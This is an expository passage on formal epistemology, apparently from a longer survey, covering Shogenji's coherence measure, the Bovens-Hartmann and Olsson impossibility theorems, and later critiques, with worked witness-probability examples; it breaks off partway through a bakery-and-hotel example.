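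### Sets of equal strength

Shogenji returned to whole sets of beliefs in *Is Coherence Truth Conducive?* (1999) and argued that Klein and Warfield's kind of comparison was unfair. He imagined an extremely cautious person who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sleep sometimes, and that someone is humming some tune somewhere. Her beliefs are unrelated, but they are so vague that they are almost certainly all true. The beliefs that make up medical science are closely connected, but they are more specific, and some of them are almost certainly false.

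Shogenji proposed to remove this advantage by comparing only sets with the same total individual strength, which is the product of their members' separate probabilities. His measure of coherence is the joint probability of the members divided by this strength, so the more coherent of two such sets is always more probable. If two sets both have a strength of 0.1 and their coherence measures are 2 and 3, their joint probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3.

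This follows from the definitions alone, so it is not much of a discovery about coherence. Schippers showed that all the other measures he examined fail the same test. For example, suppose two independent claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while two other claims each have a probability of 0.3 and are both true with probability 0.08. Both pairs have a strength of 0.09. The second pair has the greater overlap (0.15 compared with 0.10), so it is more coherent by that measure, but it is less probable (0.08 compared with 0.09).

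Shogenji defended his proposal with a comparison to experience. Bill has a hunch that someone is humming some tune somewhere. Later he hears humming and believes that Arnold is humming Schoenberg's "Transfigured Night" in his study. The hunch may well be more likely to be true than the belief based on experience, because the tune is hard to recognise. We would not conclude that experience is a poor guide to truth, because a fair comparison requires two beliefs that were equally probable to begin with.

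Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive*, replied that one example doesn't show that we should always hold strength equal. Doing so would make no sense if we wanted to know whether strength itself leads to truth. Experience has nothing to do with strength, but strength is part of Shogenji's measure. In Olsson's comparison, researchers testing a drug for high blood pressure should give all the patients the same diet, because diet also affects blood pressure. But if they are testing a whole way of life that includes diet, giving everyone the same diet would remove part of what they want to test.

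Shogenji's final view did not depend on this proposal. He agreed with Merricks that we should judge single beliefs, but he concluded that coherence by itself has no bearing on whether a single belief is true.

### Probability given the reports

Olsson's other objection to Shogenji also applies to Klein and Warfield. They all used the probabilities that propositions have before we take into account that anyone believes them. But in the story, the detective does have her beliefs, and she has witnesses and other evidence for them. These facts may bear on whether her beliefs are true, and we should use all the relevant evidence. Cross had made a similar point about BonJour in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*.

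In 2002 Olsson distinguished two things that "truth-conducive" could mean:

- **Propositional:** if one set of propositions is more coherent than another, it has a higher prior probability of being true as a whole.
- **Doxastic:** if one set of believed propositions is more coherent than another, it is more likely to be true as a whole, given that someone believes each of its members.

The second meaning extends to reports of any kind. Let E1 and E2 be reports of A1 and A2, and let F1 and F2 be reports of B1 and B2. If A1 and A2 are more coherent than B1 and B2, then propositional truth-conduciveness requires P(A1 and A2) > P(B1 and B2), while the second meaning requires P(A1 and A2 | E1, E2) > P(B1 and B2 | F1, F2).

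The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with another version of the Tweety example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose each report is four times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false, and the reports are conditionally independent. To update the probabilities, we multiply the prior probability of each possibility by 4 for every report that would then be true.

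| What Tweety is | Prior probability | After Jane and Carl | After Rick too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.01 | × 16 = 0.16 | × 64 = 0.64 |
| Other flightless bird | 0.002 | × 16 = 0.032 | × 16 = 0.032 |
| Flying bird | 0.188 | × 4 = 0.752 | × 4 = 0.752 |
| Flightless, not a bird | 0.5 | × 4 = 2 | × 4 = 2 |
| Flying, not a bird | 0.3 | × 1 = 0.3 | × 1 = 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 3.244 | 3.724 |

Dividing by the total gives the posterior probabilities. Jane and Carl are both right if Tweety is any flightless bird, which had a probability of (0.16 + 0.032) / 3.244, or about 0.059, before Rick spoke. All three are right only if Tweety is a penguin, which has a probability of 0.64 / 3.724, or about 0.172, after he spoke. The larger set is now nearly three times as probable as the smaller set was before Rick spoke, although it was less probable before anyone spoke, at 0.01 compared with 0.012.

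The general formula, which Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, derive for n conditionally independent and equally reliable reports, is:

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the prior probability that all the contents are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The number x is the probability of a report if its content is false, divided by its probability if it is true. In the Tweety example, x is 1/4, and a₀ to a₃ for all three reports are 0.01, 0.002, 0.688 and 0.3.

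Rick's report raises the probability so much because it favours the one possibility that makes sense of what Jane and Carl said. But the report has to be credible enough to make up for the extra risk of error that comes with another claim. If each report were only 1.1 times as likely when true as when false, the probability would be 0.0136 for the two reports and 0.0124 for all three, so the larger set would be less probable.

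Klein and Warfield were still right that a set of beliefs can never be more probable than a part of it on the same evidence. Given all three reports, for example, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is about 0.18, slightly higher than the probability that it is a penguin. But they wrongly assumed that this limit also applies when we compare what someone believed before she got a new report with what she believes afterwards.

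The example also meets Merricks's requirement when we take the reports into account. Rick's report raises the probability that Tweety is a bird from 0.29 to 0.38, and the probability that Tweety cannot fly from 0.68 to 0.72.

Bovens and Olsson (2002), in *Believing more, risking less*, were the first to show that the second of the three claims is false for beliefs. In their example, a detective routinely trusts several independent witnesses. One tells her that Dunnit drove away from a robbery at high speed, another that he owns the right type of gun, and a third that he put a large sum of money in the bank the next day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dunnit is guilty with probability 0.1. Each of the three facts holds with probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.05 if he isn't, independently of the others. If each witness is nine times as likely to make a report when it is true as when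 it is false, the first two reports are both true with probability 0.79 and all three with probability 0.92, so the detective lowers her risk of error by believing the third report as well.

Bovens and Hartmann used this comparison as a rule for accepting new information. Suppose someone is only just confident enough in what she has heard to believe it. She should then add a new report if and only if the enlarged set is at least as probable, given all its reports, as the old set was. This works well for the money in the bank. But suppose the detective also hears that it rained in Paris that day, which now has a probability of 0.95. Since the weather in Paris has nothing to do with the robbery, adding it to her first two beliefs lowers the probability that they are all true from 0.79 to 0.75. By this rule, she should not believe it. Merricks's complaint that a growing system can be penalised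 merely for its size therefore still has some force even when we take the reports into account.

The doxastic definition, which has become standard although Lydia McGrew has criticised it, raises the question of what kind of probability it uses. On one influential view, a person who fully believes something gives it a probability of 1. On that view, if we used her own probabilities, all her beliefs would be certain given that she holds them, and no belief system could be more probable than another. Olsson avoided this by taking the probabilities to be objective, as Klein and Warfield had done, though he left open what objective probability is. The problem doesn't arise when a person assesses someone else's beliefs, or her own memories, since she can doubt that things happened as she seems to remember.

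### What to hold equal

Coherentists can accept that less coherent reports are sometimes more probable because they come from better witnesses. Suppose that two poor witnesses both name Steve, one of ten equally likely suspects, and that each is only twice as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Two much better witnesses say "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James", and each report is 20 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The better witnesses agree less, but the probability that both are right is 0.82, compared with 0.31 for the poor ones. If the first two witnesses were as good as the others, the probability that both were right would be 0.98.

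A fair comparison therefore requires witnesses who are equally reliable and equally independent, and whose reports are neither infallible nor worthless. If the reports are infallible, their contents are certain however coherent they are. If the reports are worthless and independent, they leave the prior probabilities unchanged, so the two kinds of truth-conduciveness are equivalent and Klein and Warfield's argument applies again.

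Bovens and Hartmann also hold equal how expected the information is, which they measure by the prior probability that all of it is true. Bovens and Olsson had recommended this in 2000. In their example, two witnesses say that a dog died of witchcraft. Of two equally reliable witnesses to another dog's death, one says it died of cancer and the other says it died of pneumonia, which can both be true. The witchcraft reports agree perfectly, but they are still less likely to be true because witchcraft was so improbable to begin with.

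By 2002 Olsson had changed his mind and thought that we may hold a factor equal only if it can vary independently of coherence. He took the idea from the philosopher Robert Frazier, who pointed out that we cannot isolate the effect of one property if its degree always determines the degree of another. Olsson ruled out a factor even if fixing it only limits the possible degrees of coherence.

This principle rules out holding strength equal. The Shogenji measure normally has no upper limit, but if two claims have a strength of 0.9, it cannot be more than 10/9, because their joint probability cannot be more than 1. Strength also limits overlap, since two claims that each have a probability of 0.9 must have an overlap of at least 0.8. The principle also rules out holding equal the prior probability that all the claims are true, because if that probability is 0.5, the overlap cannot be lower than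 0.5. It allows holding reliability equal, because learning that each witness tells the truth 60% of the time doesn't rule out any degree of coherence. According to Olsson, this is because strength and coherence both depend only on what the witnesses say, while reliability concerns how their reports are related to the facts.

It is less clear whether we should hold the number of reports equal. Fixing it does not limit the degree of coherence, so the principle seems to allow it. Olsson thought we should not, because adding a report usually changes how coherent the set is, whereas making a witness more reliable never does. This requirement is stricter than the one he used against holding strength equal, and his case against the overlap measure depends on it.

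A more coherent set of reports can be less likely to be true. Suppose we have bet on the roll of a die and ask witnesses how it landed. In one case there are two witnesses, and both say it landed on one. In another there are a hundred, of whom 99 say it landed on one and the last says it landed on one or two. The two witnesses agree completely, so their reports have an overlap of 1. The hundred reports have an overlap of only 0.5, because the chance of a one is 1/6 and the chance of a one or a two is 1/3. But if each report is four times as likely when it is true as when it is false, the two witnesses are right with probability 0.76, and the hundred are almost certainly right. Tweety is another example, since Rick's report slightly reduces the overlap but makes the whole set more probable.

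Someone who insists on comparing equal numbers of reports can dismiss both examples. They don't count against the Shogenji measure, which is 6 for the two witnesses and far higher for the hundred, but specific claims are a problem for it. When the father's two children agreed about a leak, they were right with probability 0.9, but when they agreed about a snake, the probability was only 0.27. The Shogenji measure is 5 for the leak and 100 for the snake, because a snake was much less likely to begin with. This comparison is fair if we may not hold strength or prior probability equal, and the reports that are more coherent by this measure are less likely to be true.

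Olsson concluded that neither measure is truth-conducive, even when the reports are independent, somewhat credible, and equally reliable. In 2002 he considered it an open question whether any other measure is, though he was pessimistic.

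## The impossibility theorems of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson

Two theorems soon answered the question that Olsson had left open. Bovens and Hartmann published the first in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and restated it as a conflict among four principles in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). Olsson proved the second in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) and included it in his book *Against Coherence*. He learned of the other result only as he was finishing the paper. Roughly, both theorems show that no informative measure of coherence is truth-conducive, even under conditions that favour the coherentist. But they differ in those conditions and in their definitions of "truth-conducive", which affects how much they weaken the case for coherentism.

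### Conditions that favour coherence

Both theorems compare reports that have some individual credibility but are not infallible. The sources are equally reliable and conditionally independent, so each report depends only on whether its own content is true. Both theorems also rely heavily on the Content Determination Thesis, which implies that changing the witnesses' reliability does not change the coherence of their reports. Each proof describes two sets of reports whose order of probability reverses when the witnesses' reliability changes. Since their order of coherence stays the same, coherence and probability must rank the two sets differently at some level of reliability.

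Bovens and Hartmann compare the problem to a doctor who prescribes two drugs together and wants to know whether one of them is effective. She has to vary its dose while keeping the dose of the other fixed. If a larger dose helps patients at some doses of the other drug and harms them at others, she can't say that the drug is effective by itself. Coherence turns out to be like this drug and reliability like the other, because the effect of greater coherence can depend on how reliable the sources are.

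### Three witnesses and two robberies

Bovens and Hartmann's formula for the probability that several reports are all true, which gave the figures for Tweety, takes a few steps to derive. Suppose three witnesses each make a report with probability p if its content is true and with a smaller probability q if it is false.

1. If exactly i of the three contents are false, the probability of hearing all three reports is p³⁻ⁱ × qⁱ, because each report depends only on its own content.
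2. Let x be q / p. The probability in the first step is then p³ × xⁱ.
3. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i contents are false. By Bayes's rule, the probability that all three are true is a₀p³ divided by the sum of a₀p³, a₁p³x, a₂p³x² and a₃p³x³.
4. The factor p³ cancels, which leaves:

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

The more reliable the witnesses are, the smaller x is.

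In Bovens and Hartmann's example, a₀ to a₃ are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for one set of reports and 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 for the other. They left the contents of the reports abstract. For a concrete version, suppose there has been a robbery at a harbour and another at a museum, each with 300 equally likely suspects. Each robbery has three witnesses, who each give one description of the robber, such as that he is tall or has a limp.

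| Descriptions that a suspect fits | Harbour suspects | Museum suspects |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 15 | 15 |
| Exactly two | 90 | 60 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 210 |
| None | 165 | 15 |

The comparison seems fair because both sets contain three reports, the witnesses are equally reliable, and the prior probability that all three reports are true is 0.05 in both cases.

Suppose that each report is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. A suspect who fits two of the descriptions then counts for a tenth as much as one who fits all three, a suspect who fits one for a hundredth, and a suspect who fits none for a thousandth. The total for the harbour is 15 + 9 + 0.3 + 0.165, or about 24.5, so the probability that all three witnesses are right is 15 / 24.5, or 0.61. The total for the museum is about 23.1, and the probability is 0.65.

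| How much likelier each report is if true | Harbour reports all true | Museum reports all true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 5 times | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 times | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The order reverses when x is 0.2, meaning that each report is exactly five times as likely if true as if false. Good witnesses seldom make two mistakes between them, so the number of suspects who fit all but one of the descriptions matters most. There are 90 of these at the harbour and only 60 at the museum. Poor witnesses often make two mistakes, and 210 suspects at the museum fit just one description, compared with 30 at the harbour.

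No measure that depends only on the contents of the reports can be right at every level of reliability. If it ranks the harbour reports as more coherent, it is wrong when the witnesses are good, because the museum reports are then more probable, and if it ranks the museum reports as more coherent, it is wrong when the witnesses are poor.

For sets of four or more reports, Bovens and Hartmann showed how to construct such rivals. They start with a set that has a nonzero probability that exactly two of the contents are false. They then take away some of that probability, moving one third of the amount to the possibility that exactly one content is false and two thirds to the possibility that exactly three are. The prior probability that all the reports are true stays the same, but the new set is less likely to be true than the old one if x is below 1/2 and more likely if x is above 1/2.

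### Why two reports are not enough

Bovens and Hartmann needed three reports because they held the prior probability of the whole set equal. Without that condition, two reports are enough. In one of their examples, the prior probability is 0.2 that both reports are true and 0.7 that exactly one is false. For another pair, both probabilities are 0.1. The first pair has a lower posterior probability than the second when x is 0.1 (0.74 against 0.85), but a higher one when x is 0.5 (0.35 against 0.29).

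This reversal cannot happen between two pairs with the same prior probability. The denominator of the formula for two reports can be written as a₀ + (1 − a₀)x² + a₁(x − x²). Since x is greater than x², the pair with the smaller a₁ is more probable at every level of reliability. Any measure that always ranks that pair as more coherent, as the overlap measure does, is therefore truth-conducive for such pairs.

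Bovens and Hartmann thought that all the measures then available did so too, but the Shogenji measure does not. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.5, B has a probability of 0.1, and A must be true if B is. Compare them with two claims that each have a probability of 0.25 and are both true with probability 0.1. Both pairs have a prior probability of 0.1, but the Shogenji measure ranks A and B as more coherent, with a score of 2 against 1.6. However, a₁, the probability that exactly one claim in the pair is true, is 0.4 for A and B and only 0.3 for the others, so A and B are less likely to be true however reliable the witnesses are.

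### What the first theorem rules out

Bovens and Hartmann present their result as an inconsistency among four principles:

- **Separability:** the more coherent a set of reports is, the more confident we should be that it is true, other things equal.
- **Holism:** coherence is a property of sets of reports of any size.
- **Ordering:** of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons are transitive.
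- **Probabilism:** a set's place in the ordering depends only on the probabilities of its contents.

Bovens and Hartmann compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining individual preferences into a social ranking meets four reasonable conditions. They thought ordering was the least plausible of their own four conditions, because when some reports in a set support each other and others conflict, there may be no answer to whether that set is more coherent than another. Their own ranking therefore leaves some pairs of sets unranked.

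This is plausible for some sets, but the harbour and museum reports are not a hard case if the descriptions within each set all fit the same number of suspects. Each harbour description then fits 28% of the suspects, but 53% of those who fit any given one of the others, so the descriptions support each other. Each museum description fits 42% of the suspects, but only 28% of those who fit any given one of the others, so each counts against each of the others. Most people would surely say that the museum reports cohere less well, yet they are more likely to be true than the harbour reports if the witnesses are reliable.

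Meijs and Douven (2007) describe a similar case in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*. One set of reports says that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. Another says that this bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. They chose probabilities that give both sets the same prior probability. The first three claims are independent, while the claims about the bird support each other and overlap more. At some levels of reliability, the three unrelated claims are still more likely to be true together, given the reports, than the three about the bird.

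### Escaping by a tie

Olsson thought that Bovens and Hartmann had proved less than they claimed, because a measure could give the problem sets the same degree of coherence. The claim that more coherent sets are more probable would then imply nothing false about them. Meijs and Douven made the same point. Bovens and Hartmann had ruled this out by defining truth-conduciveness more strictly, so that a set *at least as* coherent as another must be at least as probable. Two equally coherent sets must then be equally probable at every level of reliability, and the harbour and museum reports are not. But Meijs and Douven saw no reason why a coherentist should accept this definition.

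They are right that a coherentist needn't accept it, but rejecting it has larger consequences than it seems to. If two sets are each exactly as coherent as a third, they are as coherent as each other. Suppose a bank has also been robbed. The figures are the same as for the museum, except that 30 of the suspects who fitted two descriptions now fit none. The bank reports are more likely to be true than the museum reports at every level of reliability. For example, when each report is ten times as likely if true as if false, the probabilities are 0.74 for the bank and 0.65 for the museum.

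The harbour and bank reports also switch order in probability, at x = 0.5. A measure that avoids the impossibility result by ranking such pairs as equally coherent must therefore give the harbour reports the same degree of coherence as both the museum reports and the bank reports. It must then rank the museum and bank reports as equally coherent, although which of those two sets is more probable does not depend on reliability.

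If we keep a₀ the same and move a₁ and a₃ in the same direction, with a₃ moving further, the order of the old and new sets depends on reliability, so they must tie in coherence. Any change in a₁ and a₃ can be made by combining such steps. For example, to raise a₁ by 0.01 and leave a₃ alone, we can raise a₁ by 0.02 and a₃ by 0.03, and then lower a₁ by 0.01 and a₃ by 0.03. So if a measure is truth-conducive even in the weaker sense, it must give the same degree of coherence to any two sets of three reports with the same prior probability, as long as each set leaves it possible for one, two or three of its contents to be false. Such a measure can still rank complete agreement highest, but below that the degree of coherence depends only on the prior probability.

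### Olsson's two witnesses

Olsson's theorem concerns the simplest kind of coherence, in which two independent witnesses say exactly the same thing. He called this a basic Lewis scenario, after C. I. Lewis's example of witnesses who tell the same story. He took the details of his model from a 2002 paper by Bovens and others. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and we don't know which. A reliable witness reports a claim A if and only if it is true. An unreliable witness reports A with a probability equal to A's prior probability, whether or not A is true. For example, if A is the claim that Smith committed the crime and there are ten equally likely suspects, an unreliable witness who picks a name at random says "Smith" one time in ten.

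Let h be the prior probability of A and r the probability that a witness is reliable. If A is true, a witness reports it with probability r + (1 − r)h, because she may be reliable or may hit on the truth by chance. If A is false, she reports it with probability (1 − r)h. Each report therefore multiplies the odds on A by:

1 + r / ((1 − r)h)

Two reports multiply the odds by the square of this. Converting the result back to a probability gives:

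P(A | both report A) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Now compare a crime with ten equally likely suspects and a crime with two. In each case two witnesses name Smith.

| Probability that a witness is reliable | Number of suspects | Each report multiplies the odds by | Probability that Smith did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 16 | 0.97 |
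| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 0.94 |

With ten suspects instead of two, Smith is less likely to be guilty at the start, but two witnesses who answer at random are also less likely to agree on him. If few witnesses are reliable, the low starting probability matters more, and Smith is more likely to be guilty when there are two suspects. If most witnesses are reliable, the surprising agreement matters more, and he is more likely to be guilty when there are ten. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this effect in *Testimony*, a chapter of their 2003 book, as reasoning that a story is too odd not to be true.

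Because of the reversal, no measure that gives the two cases different degrees of coherence can always rank the more probable case higher. In this model coherence can depend only on h, because both witnesses report the same proposition. If agreement on one suspect in ten is more coherent than agreement on one in two, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true when r is 0.1. If it is less coherent, the same happens when r is 0.6.

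### The general proof

To prove the theorem, Olsson had to show that the same thing can happen for any two prior probabilities. The proof uses how the posterior probability changes with h. As h rises from 0 to 1, the posterior probability first falls from nearly 1 and then rises again. It is lowest when h equals r / (1 + r), which is close to 0 if r is small and approaches 1/2 as r approaches 1. We can therefore put the lowest point anywhere between 0 and 1/2 by choosing r.

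1. Take two prior probabilities below 1/2, such as 0.1 and 0.3, and suppose that a measure makes agreement on the claim with the lower one more coherent. Choose r small enough to put the lowest point below both of them. The posterior probability then rises from one to the other, so the more coherent reports are less probable. With r at 0.1, the posterior probabilities are 0.33 and 0.45.
2. Suppose instead that the measure makes agreement on the claim with the higher prior probability more coherent. Choose r large enough to put the lowest point above both. The posterior probability then falls from one to the other, and the more coherent reports are again less probable. With r at 0.6, the posterior probabilities are 0.97 and 0.94.
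3. A truth-conducive measure must therefore give the same value, c, to agreement on any claim with a prior probability below 1/2.
4. Now take a claim with a prior probability of 1/2 or more, such as 0.8, and suppose that agreement on it has a value higher than c. Agreement on a sufficiently rare claim has a posterior probability as close to 1 as we like, but only the value c. With r at 0.6, the posterior probability is 0.996 for a claim with a prior probability of 0.01 and 0.97 for the claim that began at 0.8. The measure has gone wrong.
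5. Suppose instead that the value is lower than c. With r at 0.01, agreement on a claim with a prior probability of about 0.01 has a posterior probability of only 0.04, while the claim that began at 0.8 has one of 0.80. The measure has gone wrong again.

The measure must therefore give the same value to every case of two agreeing witnesses. Olsson calls such a measure uninformative in a basic Lewis scenario and proves that only uninformative measures can be truth-conducive there.

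### Which measures each theorem affects

The following table gives the values of six measures for the harbour and museum reports, where each description fits the same number of suspects, and for two witnesses who agree on one suspect out of ten or out of two.

| Measure | Harbour | Museum | Agreement, ten suspects | Agreement, two suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
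| Shogenji | 2.2 | 0.69 | 10 | 2 |
| Fitelson | 0.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Douven and Meijs | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Roche | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Hartmann and Trpin | 3.1 | 0.58 | 19 | 3 |

All six measures rate the harbour reports as more coherent, so they all give the wrong ranking when the witnesses are reliable. Olsson used the example of the die to argue against the overlap measure, but he compared two reports with a hundred, which left open whether a measure could also fail on sets of equal size. The harbour and museum sets show that it can, since each has three reports.

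Olsson's theorem affects only the measures that distinguish between the two cases of agreement, which are Shogenji's, Douven and Meijs's, and Hartmann and Trpin's. The overlap measure is unaffected because it is always 1 when witnesses agree completely. Olsson acknowledged this but did not think it counted much in the measure's favor. Witnesses in court often say the same thing, and how far we should believe them varies enormously with how likely their story was beforehand and how many of them there are. The overlap measure ignores these differences, so it doesn't help us decide how far to believe witnesses who agree.

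Meijs and Douven replied that a coherentist can accept that coherence is uninformative here. The claim that more coherent reports are more probable applies only when some reports are more coherent than others, and they doubted that anyone has clear intuitions about whether one case of complete agreement is more coherent than another. The reply seems good for someone who thinks of coherence as the degree of agreement, but less good for someone who, as Lewis seems to have done, cares about how striking the agreement is.

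### Different things held equal

The two theorems hold different things equal, and Olsson thought that neither follows from the other. Bovens and Hartmann require the two sets to have the same prior probability. This condition would leave no difference in posterior probability to compare in Olsson's theorem, since claims with the same prior probability also have the same posterior probability when two witnesses agree on each and all the witnesses are equally likely to be reliable. Olsson let the prior probability vary, and both choices are open to dispute.

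The theorems also treat reliability differently. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses a fixed degree of reliability, which does not change as reports come in. Olsson's model starts with a probability that each witness is reliable, and this probability can change as the witnesses report. Olsson complained that Lewis, whom Bovens and Hartmann were criticising, had thought of reliability as uncertain and open to revision, and that no coherentist had shown any interest in the fixed kind. But he noted that Bovens and Hartmann extend their argument to uncertain reliability in a later chapter of their book.

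Olsson's theorem depends on keeping r fixed rather than x. If x is fixed, the posterior probability of a claim that two witnesses agree on is h / (h + (1 − h)x²), which always rises with h, so there is no reversal. With x at 0.1, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.92 when there are ten suspects and 0.99 when there are two. In Olsson's model, x varies even when r is fixed, because an unreliable witness is less likely to happen to make a claim with a lower prior probability. When r is 0.1, a report that names Smith is 2.1 times as likely if he is guilty when there are ten suspects, but only 1.2 times as likely when there are two. The witnesses in the two cases are therefore equally reliable as measured by r, but not as measured by x. Keeping r fixed is reasonable if we are wondering whether our witnesses can be trusted at all.

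### What the theorems do not show

Olsson later said the two results create a "mind-boggling paradox", because we rely on coherence all the time, in science and in everyday life. Part of the answer is that the theorems refute only the comparative claim that a higher *degree* of coherence always goes with a higher probability. In all four rows of the table about Smith, the agreement of the two witnesses still made his guilt more probable than it was before.

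Some comparisons still hold at every level of reliability. Suppose that three harbour witnesses all say that the robber is one of the 15 suspects who fit every description. The prior probability is still 0.05. If each report is ten times as likely when true, the probability that the witnesses are right is now 0.98, compared with 0.61 when they gave different descriptions. If each report is only twice as likely when true, it is 0.30 instead of 0.17. The formula shows that the same holds for any number of reports. Witnesses who agree completely are either all right or all wrong, and all being wrong is the least likely kind of error at every level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, used this fact to build their ranking.

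The theorems also don't show how often coherence misleads us, because a single exception is enough to refute the claim that more coherent reports are always more probable. Someone who knows roughly how reliable her witnesses are can work out which set of reports is more probable. Without that knowledge, she may still find coherence a good rule of thumb, a possibility that Angere (2008) explored in *Coherence as a heuristic*.

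The theorems also do not show that coherence is impossible to define, although Olsson wrote in his book that it is "in a sense not definable" (quoted by Meijs and Douven). We can define the overlap measure, and it captures much of what we mean by agreement. Its failure to track probability would be a reason to call it a bad definition only if tracking probability were part of what we mean by coherence. Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence*, concluded instead that coherence has several components, which a single number cannot represent.

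Both proofs are about measures defined by probabilities, but Olsson doubted that other accounts would do better. He considered Paul Thagard's theory, which holds that we should accept and reject claims in whatever way satisfies the most constraints. One constraint is that if one claim explains another, we should accept both or reject both. Olsson thought this theory was similar enough to the probabilistic ones to have the same problem. He also argued that how likely a set of reports is to be true depends on much more than how their contents are related, whatever we take that relation to be. This second argument is better, since any account based only on the contents will give the same result for good witnesses as for poor ones. But it is not a proof, because a coherentist of Thagard's kind might not accept that the probabilities in the proofs correctly measure how credible the claims are.

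Even if the theorems had turned out the other way, Lewis would still have needed to show that a high degree of coherence makes memories very probable, however slight their reliability. Olsson pointed out that a truth-conducive measure would not have established this, because the more probable of two sets of memories might still be very improbable. Bovens and Hartmann's ranking has the same limit, because it also only compares sets.

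## Disputes over the assumptions of the theorems

A coherentist can accept that both proofs are valid and still reject one of their assumptions. Critics have questioned what Bovens and Hartmann, and Olsson, held equal, whether reports should be conditionally independent, whether coherence depends only on what people report, and whether probability is the right tool. But rejecting an assumption is not by itself enough to defend the claim that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, because the counterexamples may still hold under whatever assumption replaces it.

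### What to hold equal

Olsson allowed us to hold a factor equal only if it can vary independently of coherence. So we cannot restrict the comparison to sets whose individual claims were equally probable to begin with, because those probabilities limit how coherent the claims can be. Huemer gave a counterexample to this principle, in which G equals 2E + F, and F equals D + E. Suppose, for example, that a person's fitness is the sum of her exercise and sleep scores, and that her health is her fitness plus twice her sleep score.

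| | Exercise (D) | Sleep (E) | Fitness (F) | Health (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Second person | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Fitness is good for health, other things equal. Suppose one person is fitter than another but less healthy because she sleeps less. To isolate the effect of fitness, we should compare people who sleep equally well. Olsson's principle forbids this comparison because sleep affects fitness in this example, since someone who scores 2 for sleep cannot score less than 2 for fitness. Under the principle, we would have to conclude that fitness is not good for health, even other things equal.

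*The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions* (Schupbach 2015) gives a similar example from medicine. Smoking affects what people eat, but researchers who want to know whether diet affects the risk of lung cancer should still compare smokers with smokers. Meijs and Douven had also found the principle too strict. If the prior probability that all the claims are true is 0.05, the Shogenji measure can still take infinitely many values, though none below 0.05.

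These objections seem decisive against Olsson's principle, but they leave open what we should hold equal instead. Schupbach also rejected the opposite rule, that we should hold equal everything that doesn't fix the factor we are studying. For example, if we studied whether depression affects body weight by comparing only people with the same diet, we would miss one of the main ways it might. The rule also has conflicting implications for the Shogenji measure. We could hold equal either the product of the individual probabilities or the probability that all the claims are true, but holding both equal fixes the measure. Schupbach concluded that the right rule lies somewhere between the two extremes and that more work is needed to find it.

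Bovens and Hartmann compared sets of reports while holding equal the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that all the reports are true. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer proposed also requiring each claim in one set to have the same prior probability as the corresponding claim in the other. He reasoned that coherence does not determine how probable a single claim is by itself, so this probability is one of the "other things" that should be equal. He thought that nobody could prove the theorem with this condition added.

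Meijs and Douven had already suggested holding equal the prior probabilities of the individual claims, rather than that of the whole set. They argued that once we know how probable each claim is, the probability that all of them are true depends on their coherence. They knew of no counterexample under this condition but could not prove that none existed.

### Two, three and four reports

The proposal works for two reports. If a and b are the prior probabilities of their contents, and j is the prior probability that both are true, then exactly one is true with probability a + b − 2j, and neither is true with probability 1 − a − b + j.

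1. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, the probability that both are true, given the reports, is j divided by j + (a + b − 2j)x + (1 − a − b + j)x².
2. Collecting the terms that contain j turns the denominator into j(1 − x)² + K, where K = (a + b)x(1 − x) + x².
3. Dividing the top and bottom by j gives 1 / ((1 − x)² + K / j). Since K is positive and does not depend on j, this probability rises whenever j rises.
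4. The Shogenji measure is j / ab, which also rises with j if a and b stay the same.

The more coherent of two such pairs is therefore always more likely to be true, however reliable the witnesses are. The same holds for the overlap measure, which also rises with j.

Holding the product of the claims' individual probabilities equal, as Shogenji did, does not guarantee that the more coherent pair is more likely to be true. Suppose that two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and are both true with probability 0.1, while two others each have a probability of 0.3 and are both true with probability 0.095. The product is 0.09 for each pair, and the first pair is more coherent on Shogenji's measure (1.11 against 1.06). But if all four claims are reported, and each report is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that both claims are true is 0.55 for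 the first pair and 0.67 for the second.

For three reports, even equal individual priors are not enough. In an invented example, one person has robbed a bakery and another a hotel. Each crime has 100 equally likely suspects and three witnesses, and each witness gives one description of the robber that fits exactly 30 suspects.

| Descriptions that a suspect fits | Bakery suspects | Hotel suspects |
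|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 6 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 75 | 12 |
| None | 20 | 52 |

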